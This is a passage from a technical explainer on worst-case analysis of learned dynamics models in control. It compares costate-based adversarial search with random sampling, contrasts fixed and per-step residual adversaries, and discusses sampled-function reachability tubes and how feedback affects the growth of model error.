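For every system, they compressed 1,000 random Fourier features to 100 and set β = 2. With the small training sets, the regression has to estimate 100 weights for each component of the state from only 130 to 150 transitions.

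They then fixed a starting state and ran 50 forward-backward passes from the fitted weights to find a high cost, and did the same to find a low one. For the random method, they drew 1,000 sequences of weights, choosing new weights uniformly from the plausible set at every step, and kept the highest and lowest costs. Even if a backward computation took four times as long as a simulation, 50 passes would take only as long as 250 simulations.

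### The ranges of cost

For all three systems and every training-set size plotted, the true cost lay between the lowest and highest costs found by the search. This held even with few rollouts, when the fitted model's prediction could be poor, most visibly for the pendulum.

A search that stops at a local optimum can only make the range too narrow, so the full range of plausible costs must also have contained the true cost. If the code omitted β, as the printed formula does, the full ranges were wider than the plotted ones.

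The ranges shrink with more rollouts because the extra data reduce σ, which narrows the confidence bands and leaves the adversary less room to alter the dynamics. The highest and lowest costs move towards the fitted model's prediction, and that prediction moves towards the true cost. With enough rollouts, the gaps between them almost disappear. Agudelo-España and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2021 preprint, which used the chi-squared radius instead of β = 2.

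The 1,000 random draws gave much narrower ranges than the search did. The difference was largest with few rollouts, which is when an engineer most needs to know how bad the outcome could be.

### Why random draws miss the worst case

A point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R in m dimensions has an average squared distance from the centre of R²m/(m + 2). By symmetry, the m coordinates contribute equally to this, so the standard deviation in any one direction is R/√(m + 2), or about 0.1R for m = 100. Most of the ball's volume is near its surface, but a typical point there is only a little way out in any given direction, because its distance from the centre is spread across many directions.

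The ellipsoid of plausible weights is a stretched ball, and the residual at a given state depends only on position along one direction of that ball. The two ends of this direction correspond to the edges of the confidence band. The residual of a random draw therefore has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the band's half-width, and fewer than one draw in ten million gets halfway from the centre to either edge.

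Independent draws also partly cancel over time. Take a system that simply adds up its errors,

x⁺ = x + f,

where f can be anything between −b and b, and let the cost be the state after 50 steps from x = 0. The adversary chooses b every time and reaches 50b. The sum of 50 random residuals has a standard deviation of √50 × 0.099b = 0.70b. The largest of 1,000 such sums is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or 2.3b, which is 4.5 per cent of the adversary's total.

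More draws help very little. A million would reach about 7 per cent of the adversary's total, and reaching 10 per cent would take about two trillion. For H steps and m weights, the best of 1,000 draws reaches a share of roughly

3.24 / √(H(m + 2)),

so random sampling gets worse as the horizon grows or the model gains features.

The share depends somewhat on the dynamics. If the system amplifies its state by 10 per cent at every step, a few early errors dominate the sum, so the errors cancel less and the share rises to 7 per cent. If the state halves at every step, only the last few errors matter and the share is about 19 per cent.

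The calculation also explains why the difference in cost was largest with little data. Both the adversary's total and the best random total are proportional to b, so halving the width of the band halves the gap between them but leaves the share at 4.5 per cent. When the two ranges nearly agree after many rollouts, they do so because little uncertainty remains. Random sampling is still just as poor at finding the worst case.

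*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with failures that require two unlikely events. If a dangerous input has probability δ, and a failure given that input has probability ε, plain sampling needs on the order of 1/(δε) draws to see one failure. If both probabilities are one in a thousand, that is about a million draws. The paper's example is a tractor with a trailer, which has to come near a goal and then also arrive at the right position and angles.

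Random sampling works much better when few quantities are uncertain. In the earlier two-step example, with two weights per step, 1,000 uniform draws would on average find about 90 per cent of the possible increase in cost. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) likewise needs only 1,400 draws for a small neural-network controller when it samples just the boundary of the set of uncertain inputs.

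### Better ways to draw at random

Drawing weights uniformly from the ellipsoid is a weak form of random sampling. With β = 2 and 100 weights, the residual's standard deviation is only 0.2σ. Drawing the weights from the fitted Gaussian distribution instead would raise it to σ, the value the fitted model assigns. Nearly all of these draws would lie outside the ellipsoid, but most of the residual values would stay within the band.

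An engineer can also sample the edges of the band directly, as in the random restarts described earlier. The table compares four methods on the system that adds up 50 errors.

| Method of drawing | Best of 1,000 draws, as a share of the adversary's total |
|---|---|
| Weights uniformly from the ellipsoid | 4.5% |
| Weights from the fitted Gaussian distribution | 23% |
| Top or bottom edge of the band, chosen afresh at every step | 46% |
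| Top or bottom edge of the band, kept for ten steps at a time | 100% |

The last method finds the true worst case because it has only five signs to choose, and 1,000 draws almost certainly include all 32 combinations. But it depends on a lucky guess that the worst residual keeps the same sign within each block of ten steps. The guess holds in this system because the worst residual never changes sign. In the earlier closed loop with an overcorrecting controller, the worst residual changes sign at every step, so this method would miss it. The costates give the right pattern in both systems, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it.

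The 2022 comparison shows that the search has a clear advantage over uniform draws from a large ellipsoid. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be over more carefully designed random draws. A fairer test would include draws from the edges of the band, both at single steps and in blocks of several lengths, and would give each method the same computing time.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

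The three systems are easy to learn. The nonlinear part of the source spiral consists of cosine waves, as do the random features. The pendulum's angular acceleration is a weighted sum of sin θ and ω, which are both components of its state. The Van der Pol equations contain only low powers of the state. Real residuals, such as the dry friction discussed earlier, can be much harder to represent.

The plots also follow only one test trajectory per system, so they do not show how often the range would miss the true cost. Agudelo-España and colleagues observed that the range contained the true cost but did not prove that it always will. The small β and compressed features discussed earlier could make the range too narrow. An engineer could measure the failure rate by repeating the experiment with many starting states and newly recorded training sets.

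The experiments use no hardware or feedback. Adding them would change both the worst residual and how well random draws perform. The search also beat random simulations in the earlier F-16 study, which is more realistic in this respect but did not involve a learned residual.

### Tests on larger models

Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, applied a gradient search to a much larger model, NeuralGCM. It simulates the global atmosphere by combining physical equations with a neural network. They started the simulation eight days before the peak of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. They used automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of the later temperature with respect to the starting weather, then adjusted the starting weather to make the heatwave worse, with a penalty on large adjustments.

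The comparison used 75 simulations with random perturbations. After 50 gradient steps, the search had produced a more intense heatwave than any of them, and after 75 steps its heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the worst of them. A search on a finer grid also exceeded the random simulations.

The search changed the starting weather, while the random simulations perturbed the learned part of the model, so the two methods explored different sets of possibilities. However, the search kept its largest temperature change to 5.0 °C, compared with 7.6 °C in the random simulations. Whittaker and Di Luca treat the search's 50 steps as a third less computation than 75 simulations, but each step also requires a backward computation. They studied a single event and recommend checking the result in a conventional weather model.

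In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) searched for failures in a simulated system where a neural-network controller holds a magnet above a coil. They learned the closed loop's dynamics from a few experiments and used optimal control to find a sequence of target positions that would make the magnet violate a requirement. They then tested the sequence on the original simulation. If it did not cause a violation, they added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

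Kötz and colleagues ran their method ten times for each requirement. It always found violations of two requirements within four rounds. It found violations of a third, harder requirement in six of the ten runs, using an average of 4.8 experiments. For the two easier requirements, it needed about as many experiments as the tools in a 2024 competition, or fewer. They did not compare the method with plain random sampling, and their adversary chooses the controller's targets rather than a residual. Their final check is worth copying where possible, because a failure in the learned model may not occur in the real system.

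*Keep on Going* (2025) compares random perturbations of walking robots with perturbations chosen, within the same limits, by an attacker that learns from experience. The learned attacker defeated humanoid motion policies trained on random perturbations. Random perturbations had no effect on policies trained against the attacker. This is evidence that, for controllers that use feedback, surviving random disturbances is a poor predictor of surviving the worst ones of the same size. But the attacker is a trained policy, so the comparison does not test a gradient search through a dynamics model.

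Running more trials does not show whether a search has found the worst case. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) searched for computer-generated scenes on which vision models make large errors. They ran five directed search methods and uniform random sampling on each model, with a million trials per method. Their strongest test also tried each model on the worst scenes found for the others, which suggests that six million trials on one model still missed some of its hardest scenes. They conclude that they cannot determine whether a search has converged, because they have no bound on how quickly the error can change from one scene to the next.

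## One fixed residual or a new one at every step

The searches and random draws described so far use new residual weights at every time step, but the true residual is usually one fixed function throughout a flight. If the drag on a drone at 5 m/s is 0.3 newtons now, it will be 0.3 newtons when the drone returns to that speed a second later. A per-step adversary can put the drag at the top of its confidence band the first time and at the bottom the second, which no single drag law could do.

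A fixed-residual adversary chooses one set of weights for the whole trajectory. A per-step adversary can choose those same weights at every step, so its highest cost is at least as high. If the true residual is fixed, any difference between the two costs is unnecessary pessimism.

### Where the extra pessimism comes from

The ellipsoid of plausible weights links the residual's values at different states. In the earlier two-weight example, no weights in the ellipsoid put the residual at the top of the band at both velocities. A per-step adversary ignores these links and only has to keep the residual within the band at each step. Agudelo-España and colleagues let the weights differ between steps because their confidence bounds apply to each input separately.

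Researchers have studied the same issue in Markov decision processes, where each action leads to the possible next states with certain probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a set of uncertain probabilities rectangular if the choice made at one state does not restrict the choices at others. It proves that replacing a set that links these choices with its rectangular version does not change the options of an adversary that can choose new probabilities at every step.

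An adversary could also assign different residuals to the same state at different times. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 result by Iyengar for long-run problems with rectangular sets. If the controller's rule does not change over time, an adversary free to vary the residual has a best response that assigns each state the same residual on every visit. Over a short horizon, changing the residual can still help the adversary, because the same residual has different effects with 30 steps left and with three.

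Most of the pessimism therefore comes from combining values at different states. If the plausible set contained every function inside the band, however jagged, a fixed-residual adversary could do everything a per-step adversary can on a trajectory that never visits the same state twice. The fixed-residual answer is lower only because the kernel and the ellipsoid rule out such jagged functions, so it depends more on those assumptions being right.

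### When the residual really changes

The per-step adversary is the right choice if the residual can take different values at the same state and input. Gusts cause this, as do hidden states (quantities that affect the motion but are missing from x). For example, a drone may produce less thrust for the same command when its battery is nearly empty. The per-step adversary is also right if the engineer widened the band to cover random disturbances as well as ignorance of f.

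Wear changes the residual too, but slowly. A bearing that degrades over a hundred flights barely changes during a two-second trajectory, so a per-step adversary errs on the safe side but allows much faster changes than wear can cause. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) models the dynamics as a separate unknown function for each run of the system, fixed within the run. A worst-case search should therefore use a fixed-residual adversary, with a plausible set wide enough to include the wear since the data were recorded.

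Many systems have both fixed and time-varying uncertainty. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) represents them separately, as an unknown function g(x) that never changes and a disturbance d(t) that may take any value in a known set at each moment. An adversary for this model chooses g once and a new d at every step. Tierno's earlier flight-control search did the same with constant parameters and changing noise. Separating the two requires estimating how much of the measured error comes from each.

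### The condition for a fixed residual

Suppose that W is the weight matrix that gives the highest cost when the adversary uses it at every step. Move W a small fraction ε of the way towards another allowed matrix W′. The residual now changes at all H steps at once, and by the chain rule the effects on −J add up:

ε [ p₁ᵀ(W′ − W)φ_π(x₀) + … + p_Hᵀ(W′ − W)φ_π(x_{H−1}) ],

plus terms of order ε². Since W already gives the lowest −J, the bracket cannot be negative. For component j of the state, collect the features of all the steps, each multiplied by its costate, into one vector:

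g_j = p_{1,j} φ_π(x₀) + p_{2,j} φ_π(x₁) + … + p_{H,j} φ_π(x_{H−1}),

where p_{t,j} is component j of p_t. Row j of W must then minimise g_jᵀw over the ellipsoid. By the same formula as before, with g_j in place of a single step's features,

w_j = ŵ_j − β Σg_j / √(g_jᵀΣg_j).

The per-step adversary minimises the Hamiltonian at each step and adds up the results, whereas the fixed-residual adversary chooses a single set of weights to minimise the sum over all steps. These weights generally do not minimise the Hamiltonian at any particular step, and the residual usually lies inside its band instead of at an edge. The earlier warnings about zero costates apply here to the sum g_j, and the condition is again necessary but not sufficient.

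A single forward-backward pass with the fitted weights gives a first estimate of how much the two answers will differ. To first order, the increases in cost available through component j are

per-step: β ( |p_{1,j}|σ(x₀) + … + |p_{H,j}|σ(x_{H−1}) )

fixed: β √(g_jᵀΣg_j),

where σ(x_t) is the residual's standard deviation at the state and input of step t. By the triangle inequality, the fixed value is never larger. The two are equal if the costate-weighted features, after scaling by Σ^(1/2), all point in the same direction. They can differ a great deal even when nothing cancels. If 40 steps matter equally and the uncertainties at their states are uncorrelated, the fixed value is 1/√40, or 16 per cent, of the per-step one, because all the states share the single limit β on the weights.

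### What changes in the algorithm

The simulation and the costate recursion stay the same, except that every step uses the same W. After the backward computation, the engineer adds up the vectors g_j, computes one target for each row of W, and moves the weights a fraction γ_e of the way there. This is again a Frank-Wolfe step. Its gap, which serves as the stopping test, is now the sum over the components j of

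β√(g_jᵀΣg_j) + g_jᵀ(w_j − ŵ_j).

With automatic differentiation, the engineer can skip the explicit costates and differentiate −J with respect to the shared matrix W. The rows of this gradient are the vectors g_j. With 40 steps, 100 features and two state components, the update's products with Σ also take 20,000 multiplications per pass instead of 400,000.

Some of the earlier checks need adjusting when the residual is fixed. Restarts can begin from random points on the surface of the ellipsoid, but not from a random band edge at every step. The test that repeats the search over the last ten steps no longer works, because new weights for those steps alone would change the residual partway through. The cost still cannot fall as β grows, or as the horizon grows if no stage cost is negative.

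Running both searches also provides a check on the per-step search, because the fixed-residual solution is a valid starting guess for it. If a per-step search that starts from a different guess returns a lower cost than the fixed-residual search, it has missed the maximum.

The size β also has a different meaning. If the cost is nearly linear in the weights of one component and the Gaussian model of those weights is right, the cost has a standard deviation of √(gᵀΣg), and the fixed-residual worst case is β standard deviations above the fitted model's prediction. With β = 2, the true cost has a 97.7 per cent probability of being below this worst case, even though the ellipsoid almost never contains all 100 true weights. If the cost is strongly nonlinear in the weights, this argument fails and the larger chi-squared radius is safer.

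Long horizons are a problem in unstable systems. *Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems using Unstable Periodic Orbits* (2017) uses the continuous-time version of the sum, an integral containing the costate multiplied by the effect of a constant parameter on the dynamics. On an unstable trajectory, the costate grows exponentially backwards in time, so the gradient of a time average grows without limit as the trajectory gets longer. In a worst-case search, the first few steps then dominate g_j, and the target hardly depends on the rest of the trajectory.

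### The two-step example with two controllers

In the earlier two-step example, the per-step adversary raised x₂ from 0.250 to 0.645 under the controller u = −1.5x. Consider also the gentler controller u = −0.5x, for which the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.5x + w₁ + w₂x.

Without a residual, this controller takes the state from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, so both controllers end at the same state. They also have the same per-step worst case, 0.645, but their fixed-residual worst cases are very different.

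| | u = −1.5x | u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ under the fitted model | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Costates p₁ and p₂ | 0.5 and −1 | −0.5 and −1 |
| p₁φ(x₀) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| p₂φ(x₁) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Their sum, g | (−0.5, 1) | (−1.5, −1) |
| Worst fixed weights | (0.044, −0.195) | (0.151, 0.131) |
| x₂ with the worst fixed residual | 0.497 | 0.645 |
| x₂ with a new residual at each step | 0.645 | 0.645 |

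Under u = −1.5x, the costate changes sign between the steps, so the adversary gains by pushing the state down at x = 1 and up at the next state, which is negative. The constant part of the residual, w₁, pushes the same way at both states, so the adversary loses at one step part of what it gains at the other. A negative slope w₂ pushes down at positive x and up at negative x, which helps the adversary at both steps. The worst fixed residual is therefore almost entirely slope. It pushes by −0.151 and then 0.171, compared with −0.283 and 0.254 for the per-step adversary.

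Under u = −0.5x, both costates are negative and both states are positive, so the adversary does best by pushing upwards at both steps, and positive w₁ and w₂ help it do so. The fixed residual reaches 0.6446, almost the same as the 0.6454 reached with a new residual at every step.

The fixed-residual search finds the answer for u = −1.5x quickly. Full updates from the fitted weights give x₂ = 0.490, then 0.4965 and then 0.4966. With only two weights, it is easy to check the result directly. Substituting the first step into the second gives

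x₂ = (w₂ − 0.5)² + w₁(w₂ + 0.5),

which has a single maximum on the circle ‖w‖ = 0.2 and none inside it. The first-order estimates also predicted the difference. From the fitted weights, the fixed-residual increase is 61 per cent of the per-step one for u = −1.5x and 99 per cent for u = −0.5x.

If the residual is fixed, u = −1.5x has the lower worst case for this cost. An engineer who ran only the per-step search would miss this and conclude that the two controllers are equally vulnerable.

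The difference can be much larger over a long horizon. Take the closed loop x⁺ = −rx + f, where r is between 0 and 1 and f is an unknown constant between −b and b. A fixed f moves the state to at most b/(1 + r) in the long run, while an adversary who alternates between b and −b reaches b/(1 − r). The overcorrecting drone described earlier is the case r = 0.5, where the limits differ by a factor of three. For r = 0.9, they are 0.53b and 10b, so the per-step answer is 19 times too high if f is constant. But if f could depend freely on x, a single function equal to −b for positive x and b for negative x would push the state just as far as the alternating adversary. The engineer therefore needs a physical reason to believe f is constant before relying on the lower number.

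### Drawing whole functions at random

Changing the residual at every step has the opposite effect when the changes are random. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of

x⁺ = 0.95x + θ + noise,

first with a random offset θ that stayed constant and then with a new θ at every step. The trajectories with new offsets spread out much less. If θ has standard deviation s, its contribution to the spread eventually reaches 20s when it is constant but only 3.2s when it is redrawn, because independent offsets partly cancel. Redrawing therefore understates the uncertainty caused by a fixed unknown, whereas a per-step adversary may overstate it.

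Hewing and colleagues sample trajectories that are each consistent with one function. They draw the first step, add it to the data as if it were a measurement, update the Gaussian process, and then draw the next. The computation grows with the cube of the horizon. Drawing one weight vector for a feature model and using it for the whole trajectory takes less computation. In their examples, ten features gave results almost indistinguishable from those of the exact method, but the examples had only one state, and Hewing and colleagues expect complex applications to need hundreds or thousands of features.

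Drawing whole functions also avoids most of the weakness of the random draws in the previous section. If the cost is nearly linear in the weights of one component, the highest cost among 1,000 functions drawn from the fitted Gaussian is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the horizon, while the fixed-residual adversary reaches β standard deviations. The random draws therefore produce a larger increase than an adversary with β = 2, since most of them lie outside its ellipsoid, but only 29 per cent of the increase for β = 11.1.

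### How many functions are enough

A random sample of functions might miss the true one by a wide margin. Prajapat and colleagues calculated how many functions an engineer must draw from the fitted Gaussian process for at least one of them to be ε-close to the truth, meaning within ε of it at every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(κ + ψ(ε)))).

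Before any data are observed, a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ε of its mean everywhere with probability e^(−ψ(ε)), where the kernel determines the small-ball exponent ψ(ε). The constant κ, which depends on the data, the noise level and the norm bound B, limits how unusual the true function can be relative to the fitted mean.

The proof uses the fact that conditioning on data makes the draws more concentrated, so each still lands within ε of the fitted mean with probability at least e^(−ψ(ε)). Moving the target from the mean to the true function multiplies this probability by at least e^(−κ). Each draw therefore lands within ε of the true function with probability at least q = e^(−(κ + ψ(ε))), and N independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − q)^N. The formula makes this at most δ/2 and leaves the other δ/2 for the chance that κ is too small.

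The true function only has to satisfy the norm bound B and does not have to be a random draw from the Gaussian process. The scenario approach, a common sampling method in control, instead assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples.

The number of sampled functions required grows exponentially with κ + ψ(ε). At 99 per cent confidence, a sum of 5 requires 784 functions, a sum of 10 about 117,000 and a sum of 20 about 2.6 billion. For the Gaussian kernel, ψ(ε) grows at most in proportion to (ln(1/ε))^(1+d), where d is the number of inputs to the residual. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 8 for two inputs and by 2,048 for ten. For Matérn kernels, which are rougher and also common, ψ(ε) can grow even faster.

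*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version for functions drawn before any data. Its exponent is the number of state components multiplied by B²/2 + ψ(ε). With B = 5 and 99 per cent confidence, the B²/2 term alone requires 1.2 million functions for one component and about 9 × 10¹⁶ for three.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, and they use 30 functions in their Gaussian process experiments. At 99 per cent confidence, 30 functions satisfy the formula only if the exponent is below about 1.95. Their main method still kept the cost within its limit throughout training on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A controller planned using only the fitted mean exceeded the limit on both tasks.

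They also compared drawing whole functions with drawing fresh random values at every step, using five runs of each task. Neither the fresh values nor whole functions drawn before the data and then clipped to the confidence band caused any violations. Whole functions redrawn after each update caused small violations on the cart. The theory does not cover fresh values, and Hewing and colleagues' result suggests that fresh values understate the risk, but this problem did not appear in these two tasks.

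### A tube around the samples

Even the ε-close function does not predict the true trajectory exactly. Prajapat and colleagues therefore surround each sampled trajectory with a tube. Let L limit how fast two states can move apart in one step under the true dynamics, and let the process noise be at most η in size. If the residual enters the state directly, the gap between the true state and the ε-close sample's prediction grows from one step to the next by the rule

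new gap ≤ L × old gap + ε + η.

After k steps, the gap is at most

(ε + η)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The engineer does not know which sample is ε-close, so the reachable set at step k is the union of balls of this radius around all N predicted states. These sets contain the true state at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The samples represent the main uncertainty, and each stays fixed across steps, so only the leftover error ε and the noise build up from step to step.

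For a controller that plans again at every step, Prajapat and colleagues also remove falsified samples. After each real step, every sample makes a new prediction from the measured state. If this differs too much from the sample's previous prediction at any future step, the controller drops that sample. The threshold i steps ahead is

L^i (ε + η) + 2ε(1 + L + … + L^(i−1)).

The ε-close sample can never exceed this threshold, so it is never removed. Removing samples makes the controller less cautious over time and is part of the proof that its planning problem stays solvable. It also relies on the residual being fixed, because a measurement at one state can then rule out a function along with its values at all other states. If the residual could change at every step, the same measurement would rule out nothing about the future.

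### The car and the pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested the reachable set on a simulated car making an evasive lane change. The residual had three outputs and depended on the heading and the steering angle. They trained the model on 45 noise-free measurements on a grid. They used a horizon of 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, about three seconds, and a confidence level of 99 per cent.

They drew 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions. Larger samples gave a smaller ε and a narrower tube, although ε eventually changed little. With enough samples, the whole reachable set stayed within the track. They chose a feedback gain and a way of measuring distance that made L only 1.0016, so the radius after 51 steps was about 53 times the one-step error. With L = 1.2, the radius would have been about 55,000 times the one-step error.

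For comparison, they used the method from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), which encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid at each step and applies the worst model error to all of them at the next step. This treats the residual at each step as unrelated to the others. The ellipsoids grew exponentially, were extremely conservative by step 14, and became too large to compute over longer horizons. The sampled set did much better on the same manoeuvre, but the ellipsoid method does not need millions of simulations.

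The pendulum test included the planning controller and the removal of samples. The pendulum was 10 metres long, the residual again depended on two inputs, and the data consisted of 36 measurements. For ε = 0.002 and 99.9 per cent confidence, 70 functions were enough. The controller brought the pendulum upright and kept its speed and input within their limits. L was 0.96, so the tube's radius could never exceed 25 times the one-step error.

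The required number of functions depends strongly on the problem, as the contrast between 70 and 20 million shows. Both tests used the bounded-noise version of the formula, in which 70 functions correspond to a κ + ψ(ε) of about 2.4 and 20 million to about 15. Both residuals had only two inputs and data spread evenly over the relevant region. A drone's residual with more than ten inputs could easily require more functions than any computer can simulate.

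Prajapat and colleagues also estimated ψ(ε) by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the mean, so the guarantee in these tests depends on the accuracy of that estimate. One planning iteration for the pendulum took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the 15-millisecond time step, so controlling a real pendulum would require faster computation.

### A constant unknown can have a finite price

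In some problems, the choice of adversary decides whether any controller can succeed. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studied the system

x⁺ = ax + u + w,

which starts at zero. The disturbance w may change at every step but is never larger than 1 in size. The coefficient a is an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ. The controller sees the state and may learn from its history. Ho proved that the best controller can keep the state's largest magnitude to exactly 1 + Δ in the worst case, however large Δ is.

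If a may also change at every step within the same range, no controller can guarantee any finite limit once Δ is 1 or more. At each step, the adversary gives ax the same sign as the input u, so the input can only make the state larger. The disturbance adds 1 in the same direction, so the new magnitude is at least Δ|x| + 1. For Δ = 2, the magnitude is at least 1, 3, 7 and 15 after the first four steps and 1,023 after the tenth.

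Ho's optimal controller keeps track of all values of a that are consistent with the measurements. It takes the midpoint of this interval as its estimate and chooses the input that would cancel ax if the estimate were right. For Δ = 2, the worst case unfolds as follows:

1. The disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1. Because the state was zero, this reveals nothing about a.
2. The interval is still −2 to 2, so the estimate is 0 and the input is 0. With a = 2 and w = 1, the state jumps to 3.
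3. The jump reveals a. Going from 1 to 3 with a disturbance of at most 1 requires a to be at least 2, and 2 is the largest value allowed.
4. The controller now cancels ax exactly, and the state never exceeds 1 again.

The adversary can cause one large error, but that error reveals the constant a. If a could change, knowing its past value would be useless. The adversary could switch to a = −2 at the next step, and the input of −6, meant to cancel 2 × 3, would help drive the state to −13.

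The exact value 1 + Δ applies only to this one-dimensional linear system, and Ho leaves open whether a similar result holds in higher dimensions. The advantage also depends on the controller learning during operation. A controller u = −kx with constant gain k cannot keep the state bounded for every a in the range if Δ is 1 or more, even when a never changes. For a controller that does learn, a per-step analysis can be badly misleading. With Δ = 2, every possible controller fails it, including the one that never lets the state exceed 3 when a is constant.

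## Putting the feedback controller into the analysis

The published cost ranges describe systems without feedback, because Agudelo-España and colleagues fix the input sequence in advance. Their 2021 preprint leaves the input out of the equations because it is about learning dynamics, not designing controllers. Feedback usually makes the worst case milder, but a controller that overcorrects can make it worse.

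*Local Policy Optimization for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2020) simulates a pendulum following a four-second planned movement. The motion was stable with feedback around the plan and unstable without it.

### What carries over from fixed inputs

The conditions derived earlier already cover the case where the control input depends only on the current state. The formula for the worst weights and the equivalence with the Frank-Wolfe method therefore still hold, and the costate equation uses the closed-loop Jacobian.

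Some controllers have a memory, such as one that adds up past position errors to remove a steady offset. The engineer can include this running total in the state, with its own known update rule and no residual. A predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, is also a function of the state, but its derivative has to come from the solver.

The published numbers do not apply once the controller is included, because feedback takes the system to different states, where the band may be wider or narrower. The search's advantage over random sampling would probably shrink in a very stable loop, as it did in the earlier calculation for a state that halves at every step.

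### How the controller sets the growth of errors

A simple bound shows how much depends on the controller. Let F be the true closed loop and F̂ the closed loop under the fitted model, and make two assumptions:

- At every state the real system visits, the two predict next states that differ by at most ε.
- Under F̂, two states that start a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later. The number L is the closed-loop gain.

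Both systems start from the same state. Let e_t be the distance between the true state x_t and the predicted state x̂_t. The triangle inequality gives

e_{t+1} ≤ ‖F(x_t) − F̂(x_t)‖ + ‖F̂(x_t) − F̂(x̂_t)‖ ≤ ε + L e_t.

This is the same recursion as for the tube around sampled trajectories, without the noise. After H steps it gives

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or Hε if L = 1. For H = 50, the bound is about 10ε at L = 0.9, 50ε at L = 1 and 1,160ε at L = 1.1. Below L = 1 it never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the horizon.

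Consider the plant

x⁺ = 1.1x + u + f,

where the residual f can be anything between −0.01 and 0.01 and the fitted residual is zero. With inputs fixed in advance, the gain is 1.1, and a constant residual of 0.01 causes a deviation of 11.6 after 50 steps. With the controller u = −0.2x, the gain is 0.9 and the same residual causes a deviation of 0.1. If the task tolerates a deviation of 0.5, the model may be wrong by 0.05 per step under this controller, but only by 0.0004 without it. The same learned model can therefore be adequate under one controller and unsafe under another, and a one-step test of the model cannot show which.

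For a state with several components, L depends on how the engineer measures distance. A drone's velocity error soon causes a position error, so the ordinary distance between two states can grow at first even in a stable loop. Weighting velocity errors more heavily can bring L below 1.

The bound is also larger when the confidence band widens away from the fitted trajectory. If βσ increases by at most s per unit of distance, the one-step error at the true state is at most βσ(x̂_t) + s e_t, and the effective gain becomes L + s. With L = 0.9 and s = 0.15, errors can grow by up to 5 per cent per step. The multiplier after 50 steps is about 209 instead of 10, so a loop that is stable under the fitted model may not be stable under every plausible residual.

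*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) proves a similar bound that includes this widening. But the bound combines separate limits on the steepness of the plant and of the controller, so a steeper controller always makes it larger, even if that controller stabilises the system. For the plant above with u = −0.2x, the formula gives a gain of at least 1.52 instead of 0.9, and the multiplier after 50 steps exceeds two billion. An engineer can get a useful number by calculating L for the closed loop as a whole, where the controller's correction can cancel the plant's growth.

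### Residuals that depend on the input

Choosing the controller with the smallest L to reduce the growth bound can backfire if the residual depends on the input, as it does when a drone's motors produce less thrust than commanded. Recorded flights mostly contain moderate commands, so the band is often wide for large ones. A controller that corrects errors more strongly may therefore issue commands for which the model is poor.

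An example is the plant x⁺ = x + u + f, where |f| ≤ 0.1 + 0.5u². Under the fitted model, the firm controller u = −x has L = 0 and the gentle controller u = −0.5x has L = 0.5.

| | Firm, u = −x | Gentle, u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Worst next state from x = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.205 |
| Worst next state from x = 2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Worst long-run behaviour from x = 2 | Grows without limit | Shrinks to about 0.21 |

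The firm controller is better for small errors but fails for large ones. A worst-case search accounts for this if its closed-loop Jacobian includes the derivative of the features with respect to the input.

Data recorded under feedback cause a related problem. Suppose the residual is f = w₁x + w₂u, and all recorded flights used u = −0.5x. The residual on those flights was (w₁ − 0.5w₂)x, so the data determine w₁ − 0.5w₂ but not w₂. If the engineer switches to u = −1.5x, the residual changes by −w₂x. If w₂ can be between −0.2 and 0.2, the factor that multiplies the state at each step is uncertain by ±0.2, even if the old model fits every recorded flight perfectly. Adding small, varied inputs to the controller's commands during the data flights avoids this problem.

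### Saturation and switching

Real motors have limits, so a controller's command saturates when the error is large. Suppose the earlier plant, x⁺ = 1.1x + u + f, has the controller u = −0.3x, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. While the state stays within about 1.67 of zero, each step multiplies it by 0.8. Beyond that, the input can't increase and the factor becomes 1.1.

Suppose the system starts at zero and the cost is the state after 50 steps. If the residual can be up to 0.30, the worst case is 1.50 and the input never saturates. If it can be up to 0.35, the state passes the limit after 14 steps and reaches 6.85. Raising the bound on the residual by a sixth makes the worst case more than four times as large. Repeating the search for several values of β, as suggested earlier, can reveal a sharp increase like this.

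The derivatives at the fitted trajectory don't reveal the cliff because they describe the unsaturated loop, in which a push at the first step has almost no effect on the final state. For a residual limit of 0.35, the first Frank-Wolfe gap predicts an increase of 1.75, about a quarter of the true increase. The search still succeeds here because the costates have the right signs.

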